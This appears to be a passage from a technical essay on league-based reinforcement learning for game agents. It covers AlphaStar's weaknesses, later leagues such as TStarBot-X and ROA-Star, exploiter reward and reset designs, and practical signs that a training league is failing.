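One possible explanation is that the league never learned to play a late game. If early attacks win, few agents survive long enough to practise with advanced units, and no opponent forces the others to prepare for them. This fits the Zerg agent's Ravager attacks in 28 of 30 games, the Terran agent's record in long games and its loss to Serral. But league exploiters had days between resets to develop slow strategies, and the Protoss agent held up well in long games. The explanation also doesn't account for cannon rushes, which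 are over in minutes.

The exploiters' closeness to human play probably doesn't explain these weaknesses. The penalty for departing from the supervised agent makes it hard for exploiters to invent strategies that nobody uses, but every weakness described above came from things that people do: cannon rushes, hidden Barracks, Lurkers, drops and Battlecruisers. An exploiter that stayed close to human openings should have been well placed to find them. Ladder games can't show whether AlphaStar was also vulnerable to strategies no human has tried.

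**The system reset the exploiters too soon.** A main exploiter had 4 billion steps to catch up with the main agents and find a flaw. That is enough for about six million four-minute rushes but only about 1.2 million twenty-minute games, which seriously limits longer plans. Lack of time could therefore explain the missing late game, but it explains the cannon rushes less well, unless the exploiters spent nearly all of their games catching up.

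Huang and colleagues' result with exploiters that followed a fixed human plan suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters needed a plan to follow as well as more training time. A main exploiter that explores freely may abandon the cannon rush after a few thousand failures, whereas one that must follow the plan until its next reset has to become good at it.

There may be a further reason, which nobody has tested. The exploiters had the same kind of network as the main agents and learned in the same way, so they very likely had the same trouble placing buildings. A cannon rush depends on placing Pylons where they split up the defending workers. If no exploiter could do this well, the main agents would have learned to stop only clumsy rushes, which matches how the Protoss agent fared against careless and careful opponents. For the same reason, the main agents would not have learned to deal with well-placed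 walls.

**The network could not adapt within a game.** The LessWrong post argues that AlphaStar has no representation of cause and effect, such as "if I did X then they could do Y", and only repeats responses that survived training. Liu similarly points out that AlphaStar does not plan by searching through possible continuations before each move, as AlphaGo did. The repeated drops, the repeated orders to build on Creep and the unchanged army against Serral all look like failures to draw conclusions from what had just happened.

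Some LessWrong commenters doubted that the method ruled out reasoning about causes. They noted that AlphaGo Zero's network plays at a professional level without search, even in positions it has never seen, and that a network could in principle learn such reasoning if training rewarded it. The replays partly support them, since AlphaStar built a Bunker when it saw hidden Barracks. Its network also carries a memory of the whole game.

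Huang and colleagues took their rebuilt AlphaStar, which played Protoss against Protoss, and added a component that estimates the opponent's strategy from the enemy units and buildings seen so far. They also rewarded the agent whenever scouting made the estimate more accurate. They trained one agent with these additions and one without, for five days each, and tested both against four opponents that always followed the same plan.

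| Opponent's plan | Win rate without the additions | Win rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden building for Dark Templars | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with Blink | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

Both agents favoured the same order of advanced buildings, but the agent with the additions changed it more readily to suit the opponent. For example, it built more cannons, which can detect invisible units, against Dark Templars. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the new component and the new reward, so it is unclear whether the original network could not adapt or had too little incentive to learn to. The results do show that the ordinary league left a good deal of adaptation unlearned, at least after five days. The large gain came against only one of the four plans, and the other three differences are between 6 and 10 points.

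### What the flaws cost

Despite these weaknesses, the final agents won about two thirds of their ladder games, and many of their strangest mistakes lost them only a game or two. Training an agent to win as often as possible does little to teach it how base trades work if they almost never happen, or to place factories neatly if it usually wins anyway.

Professional players who knew AlphaStar well admired it. DeepMind quoted Kelazhur as saying that its unusual play made him question how much of StarCraft's possibilities professionals had really explored. Liu found its strategies dull, but the two judgements are compatible, because opening every game with the same Adepts and Oracles can be surprising at first and boring after thirty replays. MaNa found the new games, played under the tighter limits, compelling, and added that as a professional "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

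The argument that the flaws mattered little is weakest for the rushes. If AlphaStar had won 79% of the 18 games in which opponents built near its base, as it did in the others, it would have won about ten more games, or 71 of 90 instead of 61. Under Blizzard's rating formula, that would have raised its rating by nearly 200 points. This is an upper estimate because Liu's notes may leave out rushes that failed, and it also pools three agents of different strength. But opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar used such rushes in about one game in five, so a main agent that could stop them would have rated higher even on the ordinary ladder.

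## Building a league with less computing power or stronger exploiters

Even with 384 TPUs, AlphaStar's league missed weaknesses such as cannon rushes. Later developers had far less hardware and wanted exploiters that found more weaknesses. Their leagues serve as tests of DeepMind's design choices, although most changed several things at once.

### TStarBot-X: exploiters that keep what they learned

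Tencent's TStarBot-X trained only on Zerg-versus-Zerg games on one map. Its 144 GPUs consumed training data at 1/30 the rate of AlphaStar's whole league and generated new data at 1/73 the rate, so each recorded step went through a learner about five times, compared with twice in AlphaStar.

Han and colleagues at Tencent first tried to copy AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, but the attempt failed. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built few kinds of unit. With AlphaStar's long periods between resets, very few copies of agents would have entered the league, and with shorter periods the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent. A weaker starting point made this worse, as Tencent's supervised agent lost some of its games against Platinum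 players, while AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, the next rank up.

The team's first remedy was to give exploiters more specialised starting points. It fine-tuned the supervised agent on six sets of human games, each featuring one unit or plan, such as Lurkers, Mutalisks or a worker rush. A "specific exploiter" works like a main exploiter but starts from one of these six networks, so it doesn't have to discover a unit such as the Lurker by chance.

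The second remedy was to let exploiters continue from earlier exploiters. When an "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" finishes a period, it looks for past copies of its own kind that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the current main agent and that no later exploiter has continued. It continues from the one closest to 50%, or returns to its initial supervised network if there are none. Suppose the first copy wins 35%. The second period continues from it and ends with a copy that wins 60%. That copy is too strong to continue, and the first has already been continued, so the third period starts from the supervised network. Meanwhile the main agent trains against the second copy and cuts its win rate to 48%, so the exploiter's fourth period continues from that copy. This gives the main agent time to find a partial answer before the attack becomes stronger.

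Han and colleagues also helped the main agent directly. At a few critical moments, hand-written rules pushed it towards the right response, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing an enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, they penalized the agent when its play in the first four minutes of a game strayed from that of its own copy from about 12 hours earlier. They used this copy because the main agent had long since overtaken their supervised agent, which was too weak to be a good reference.

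The full run lasted 57 days and produced 25.7 million matches and 583 agents: 124 main agents, 452 exploiters and the 7 starting networks. The exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout, whereas Han and colleagues argue that the main exploiters in AlphaStar's payoff matrix rarely caught up. The comparison favors the new design a little, because an exploiter that starts from a copy already winning up to half its games will usually look competitive, whether or not it finds anything new.

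A set of one-week runs on the full hardware is a better test. In both the miniature AlphaStar league and the new league, the main agent had 32 GPUs and the exploiters shared 64, split among four exploiters in the AlphaStar league and eight in the new one. With equal computing, the new league's main agents were clearly stronger and its exploiters used more kinds of unit. The penalty added a good deal to this, but the hand-written rules added little.

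Four strong human players then won one game out of 36. The two Master players lost all 24 of their games, but they specialised in other races and had to play Zerg. Nobody played more than 13 games. The Grandmaster who won a game remarked that the agent was "not good at multitasking".

### ROA-Star: exploiters with a plan

Another Tencent team, Huang and colleagues, worked on the exploiters' search itself. They trained Protoss against Protoss on one map, with the same four learners that AlphaStar had for each race. Each learner had 64 GPUs and processed 11,000 steps a second, compared with 50,000 in AlphaStar. They cut AlphaStar's deadlines to a tenth, so a main exploiter had 400 million steps, or about ten hours.

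Their experiment with exploiters that each followed a randomly chosen human plan was a first step. ROA-Star's exploiters are "goal-conditioned" in the same way, but the coordinator chooses their plans based on the play of the main agent, which practises 193 such plans itself. For each plan, the coordinator tracks how often the main agent wins with it and how far the agent's play departs from it. At each reset, an exploiter becomes one of the following types.

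| Type | Chance | Starts from | Plan it must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 20% | Supervised agent | None, as in AlphaStar |
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| Explorative | 50% | Supervised agent | One of the 15% that the main agent follows worst |

An exploitative exploiter starts with all the main agent's skills, so it needs no time to catch up. It spends its whole training period on one good plan, so it should find errors in how the main agent handles units. An explorative exploiter directs its search toward situations the main agent has rarely encountered.

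Agents find it hard to follow an unfamiliar plan, and they could collect most of AlphaStar's reward for doing so by making the common units and skipping the critical building. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item up to the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed. They tried six rarely used plans, including two with hidden or defensive openings that used Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiter still had not completed the last item of any plan after 400 million steps. With the new reward, it built the last item in 50% to 80% of the cases where all the earlier items were correct.

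The second change, opponent modelling, gives every agent in the league the component described earlier that estimates the opponent's strategy. This separate network learns from human replays before the league starts. It predicts how many of each unit and building the opponent has, what the opponent is researching, and whether key buildings stand outside the opponent's base. Every 30 seconds, the training procedure calculates the scouting reward from how much the network's error has fallen. It doesn't penalise a rising error, because games become harder to predict as they go on.

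To test the changes, Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days on the same hardware and compared it with the first ten days of ROA-Star.

| Measure after ten days | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate against both leagues | 70% | 84% |
| Main agent's win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

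The worst-case win rates matter most. Some member of the two leagues beat the copy's main agent 99 times in 100, while no member beat ROA-Star's more than 56 times. The test opponents all came from these two leagues, so each main agent had trained against half of them and neither faced an outsider. The copy had also processed only about 5% of the steps that an AlphaStar main agent did in 44 days. The result therefore shows that plans make exploiters more useful at this scale, but it is weaker evidence about the original AlphaStar.

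In a five-day comparison, explorative exploiters beat exploiters with random plans, and adding exploitative exploiters improved results further. This second gain bears on whether AlphaStar's late main agents still had flaws. Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the main agent, so they don't have to catch up with it, and they evidently still found strategies worth training against.

### Twenty games against the same professional

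Huang and colleagues list ROA-Star's results against human players beside AlphaStar's, but the comparison is easy to misread. AlphaStar's games against TLO and MaNa were played by agents from its first league, while its 11–3 record against "amateurs" is the final Protoss agent's ladder record against other Protoss players. ROA-Star played the following games after 50 days of training.

| Opponent (rank among Protoss professionals) | ROA-Star's wins | Losses |
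|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 20 | 0 |
| herO (2nd) | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi (19th) | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan (25th) | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed (39th) | 10 | 10 |

The three longer series come close to the repeated-play test that AlphaStar never had. Each professional played ten games, then ten more a week later. They could study replays in between and were encouraged to look for weaknesses, while the agent's weights did not change. Two of the three chose to be paid by result.

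ROA-Star led all three professionals at first, and its win rate fell as they learned. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continuously, which is fair for the games played. But to lead a series and finish it 10–10, ROA-Star must have lost more games than it won after its lead peaked. Twenty games can't show whether its win rate had levelled off or would have kept falling, though another hundred against the same professional might have. The series are still better evidence about how exploitable an agent is than AlphaStar's 30 ladder games per race.

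Huang and colleagues describe the reduction in computing power as orders of magnitude, which is an exaggeration. ROA-Star's main agent processed 44 billion steps, compared with 190 billion for AlphaStar's. The whole league, with four learners instead of twelve, ran at about a fourteenth of AlphaStar's speed, but it trained agents for only one race instead of three.

### Rewarding an exploiter for worrying its target

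A main exploiter normally learns only from the results of its games. But the main agent it attacks is a network running on the same machines, and it produces an estimate of how well it is doing. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) used that estimate to reward the exploiter at every step. They tested this in For Honor, a sword-fighting game published by Ubisoft, where some of them work.

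```
reward = R - α * γ * (1 - d) * max over a of Q(s', a)
```

R is the game's own reward, which is zero until the end. Q(s', a) is the main agent's estimate of how the game will go if it takes action a in its next state s', so the maximum is its estimate of its own prospects. The number d is 1 when the game is over and 0 otherwise, γ is the usual discount for later rewards, and α is a small weight. Suppose a win is worth 10, α is 0.01, and a hit by the exploiter lowers the main agent's estimate from +4 to −3. Ignoring γ, the extra reward rises from −0.04 to +0.03 at once, while an ordinary exploiter would get no reward until the duel ended. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra reward is never positive. Otherwise, an exploiter might prolong a good position to keep collecting it.

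They measured progress in hours because the extra evaluation takes time. Their league had one main agent and one main exploiter. The exploiter started from random weights each time and counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels. In 24 hours, the new exploiter finished 11 times in each of three runs. Exploiters with hand-written rewards for hitting or for avoiding hits finished at most nine times, and ordinary exploiters finished fewer times than that. Over 100 hours, the new exploiter finished 16 times and the ordinary one 13 times. In the best runs, the main agent trained against the new exploiter won 80% of 1,000 duels with the main agent trained against the ordinary exploiter.

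In the long run, the method saves only roughly a fifth of the time per finished exploiter. It can also do worse than an obvious hand-written reward, as it did in Atari's Boxing, where hitting the opponent is nearly always right. In Connect 4, an agent that relied entirely on its opponent's estimates failed to learn because that opponent looked only three moves ahead, which is why α is small.

A further difficulty, which Bairamian and colleagues do not test, is that the reward draws an exploiter towards positions the main agent already rates as bad for itself. The most valuable flaws to find are in positions the main agent misjudges, such as when it rates the game as even while its opponent is preparing a rush. In those positions the extra reward gives the exploiter no guidance or steers the exploiter away from them. The reward probably does more to help an exploiter regain strength after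 a reset than to help it find new flaws once it is strong.

### Leagues with fewer roles

Many builders have saved computing by dropping AlphaStar's league exploiters. Song, Jiang and colleagues did this for simulated eleven-a-side football in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), keeping one main agent and one exploiter that restarted with each generation. Even then, a generation late in the run took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate. To make up for the missing variety, they first trained several populations with different rewards, some favouring attack and others defence, and started the league from those teams. They did not train a league with league exploiters for comparison, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown.

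*Strategy Masking* (2025) used a small league for the bluffing card game Coup. Whenever a copy of the main agent enters the league, a main exploiter starts from random weights and trains for 50,000 games. Starting from random weights is practical because Coup games are short, but it would not be in StarCraft.

StarCraft Commander (SCC), a Terran agent that followed AlphaStar, saved computing power in other ways. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers filtered the human games more carefully, used a smaller network, and branched off new main agents to learn particular strategies. This last change adds variety to the agents that will face people, whereas AlphaStar relied mostly on exploiters for variety. SCC played about as well as professionals, but its speed was not limited, so its results show little about which of these changes worked.

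### Leagues since 2025, and games that did without one

Recent projects often keep AlphaStar's frozen copies but replace the learning exploiters with a fixed set of opponents. The racing agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) races its own past copies 75% of the time and otherwise faces one of 20 fixed policies, four of which optimize only lap time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) adds hand-made flawed players to a poker league so that its agent learns to take advantage of bad play as well as resist good play. The small strategy-game league in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* combines past copies with scripted bots and holds out six other bots for the final test.

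Training against a fixed set of opponents takes little computing power, but those opponents don't adapt to what the main agent learns. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures the effect in a problem outside video games, where six agents share a resource and must stop a free-rider from taking too much. On its scale of exploitability, an unprotected group scores 6. Groups trained against a fixed, always greedy opponent scored 1.90 to 2.24, while groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51. Agents trained against the fixed opponent learned to resist, but did not learn when resisting was worthwhile.

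The most serious challenge to the league design comes from an agent trained without a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game with fog of war, in which players spread armies over a grid and try to capture the enemy's base. The agent learned only from wins and losses against its current self, with no human data or past opponents. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent led the public ranking for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

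According to the argument for leagues, such an agent should have cycled through strategies or had a serious weakness, which a top player would have had a good chance of finding in 256 games. Straka and colleagues point to similar results elsewhere, including the board game Stratego and a large comparison in which well-tuned self-play with a simple regulariser matched or beat PSRO and neural fictitious play. They give their own agent a bonus for varied play and deploy a running average of its weights instead of the latest version. Fictitious play also gets its guarantee from averaging over time, but it averages strategies, and there is no such proof for averaging weights.

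Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, though. It has one kind of unit, a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land, and a beginner can discover every important idea by chance. Self-play without a league seems most promising where exploration is easy, and the result is a good reason to try it before building a league.

### StarCraft II agents in 2026

Research on StarCraft II has mostly moved away from leagues. ROA-Star still seems to be the strongest league-trained agent with published results against professionals. Work on trained networks often starts from DI-star, an open-source agent that the Chinese company SenseTime released in 2021. *TacticCraft* (2025), for example, builds on DI-star to make an agent follow tactical instructions in plain language.

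The newer approach uses general AI models that were not trained for the game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the game's interface and an empty file, and let them write and test a program that then played without the model's help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs that won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games against the Elite bot, and three more that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 against the strongest built-in bot, which cheats. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, won no games at that level. In *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the strategy while a small, fast model picked actions. The pair won four games against the three strongest bots that don't cheat, with model costs of about $3.71 a game, and lost to the first cheating bot.

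AlphaStar's supervised agent beat the Elite bot in most of its games before any league training. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) found that, in the original StarCraft, programs GPT-6 Astra wrote in one hour won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots. The new methods need far less computing power than a league and are improving quickly, but none of these projects has tested one against a strong human player.

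### What a builder has to choose

| League | Main agents and exploiters | Exploiters start from | Period before a restart or new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 3 and 9 | Supervised agent | Up to 4 billion steps (main exploiters) |
| TStarBot-X | 1 and 8 | Supervised or specialised agent, or a past exploiter | Up to 153 million steps |
| ROA-Star | 1 and 3 | Supervised agent or current main agent | Up to 400 million steps (main exploiter) |
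| For Honor | 1 and 1 | Random weights | Until an 85% win rate |
| Football | 1 and 1 | Earlier trained teams | One generation |

Nobody has published a test that varies only the number of exploiters. TStarBot-X comes closest, and its one-week runs favoured eight small exploiters over four large ones with the same total computing. But the eight also had better starting points, which is probably why they could keep up at all. With a single plain starting network, a builder would do better to run few enough exploiters that each can finish training.

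The best starting point for an exploiter depends on how strong the supervised agent is compared with the main agent. That gap widens during a run, and faster in a league with short periods. ROA-Star's main agent ended with 110 times as many steps as a main exploiter got before its deadline, against 48 times in AlphaStar. A builder can measure the gap by timing how long an exploiter that starts from the supervised agent takes to win 20% of its games against the current main agent. If that takes most of the period, some exploiters should start from the main agent or an earlier exploiter, but not all of them, because they would inherit the main agent's habits along with its skills.

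Reset rules have a similar trade-off. TStarBot-X's window of 20% to 50% is a sensible compromise because it continues only attacks that still work but are not yet overwhelming.

AlphaStar and ROA-Star gave exploiters three quarters of their learners, and TStarBot-X gave them two thirds of its training GPUs. None of the three compared its share with another. A large share is harder to justify whenever the main agent stops learning from playing against exploiters, so a builder should be ready to move machines back to the main agent during a run.

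### Signs that a league is failing

Exploiters that never win are the most obvious sign of trouble, but a league can hide them because it copies them at the deadline anyway. ROA-Star's main agent processed 44 billion steps. At 400 million steps a period, a main exploiter running at the same speed would produce about 110 copies if it never finished early. It produced 113, so it must have reached the 70% win rate that ends a period early very rarely, even though the league's exploiters were good enough to give the main agent even games. A builder can therefore learn almost nothing from the number of copies and should also record the best win rate that each exploiter reached against its target.

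The main agent's results against old opponents show whether it is forgetting. TStarBot-X's run had a healthy pattern on its last day, when the main agent won more than half its games against every agent in the league except a few of the newest exploiters. If an exploiter from the second week starts beating the main agent again in the sixth, the main agent has forgotten how to defend against it despite PFSP.

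A league can also overfit to one opponent. When Song and colleagues included the football game's built-in bot in the pool, their teams learned that it handled offside badly and sent every player forward to take advantage. Version 16 of one team had learned to defend but lost to the bot, so version 17 gave up defending and beat it again. Changing the rewards did not break this habit, so the developers removed the bot and added opponents from other runs.

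TStarBot-X had a similar problem with exploiters that always continued training from the best earlier exploiter. If their training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with nearly the same attack entered the league in quick succession, and the main agent's predictions of its own results changed abruptly when it started playing them. A builder who sees such a jump can check whether the newest exploiters really differ, for instance by comparing what they build.

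All these checks use the league's own members, so a league can pass them even if all its agents share the same weakness. Only a new exploiter, trained at length against the frozen final agent, can reveal that weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* reports this test for the fighting-game league described earlier, using the agents with the highest Elo ratings. The new exploiter won about 94% of its games against the league's agent, whichever side that agent played.
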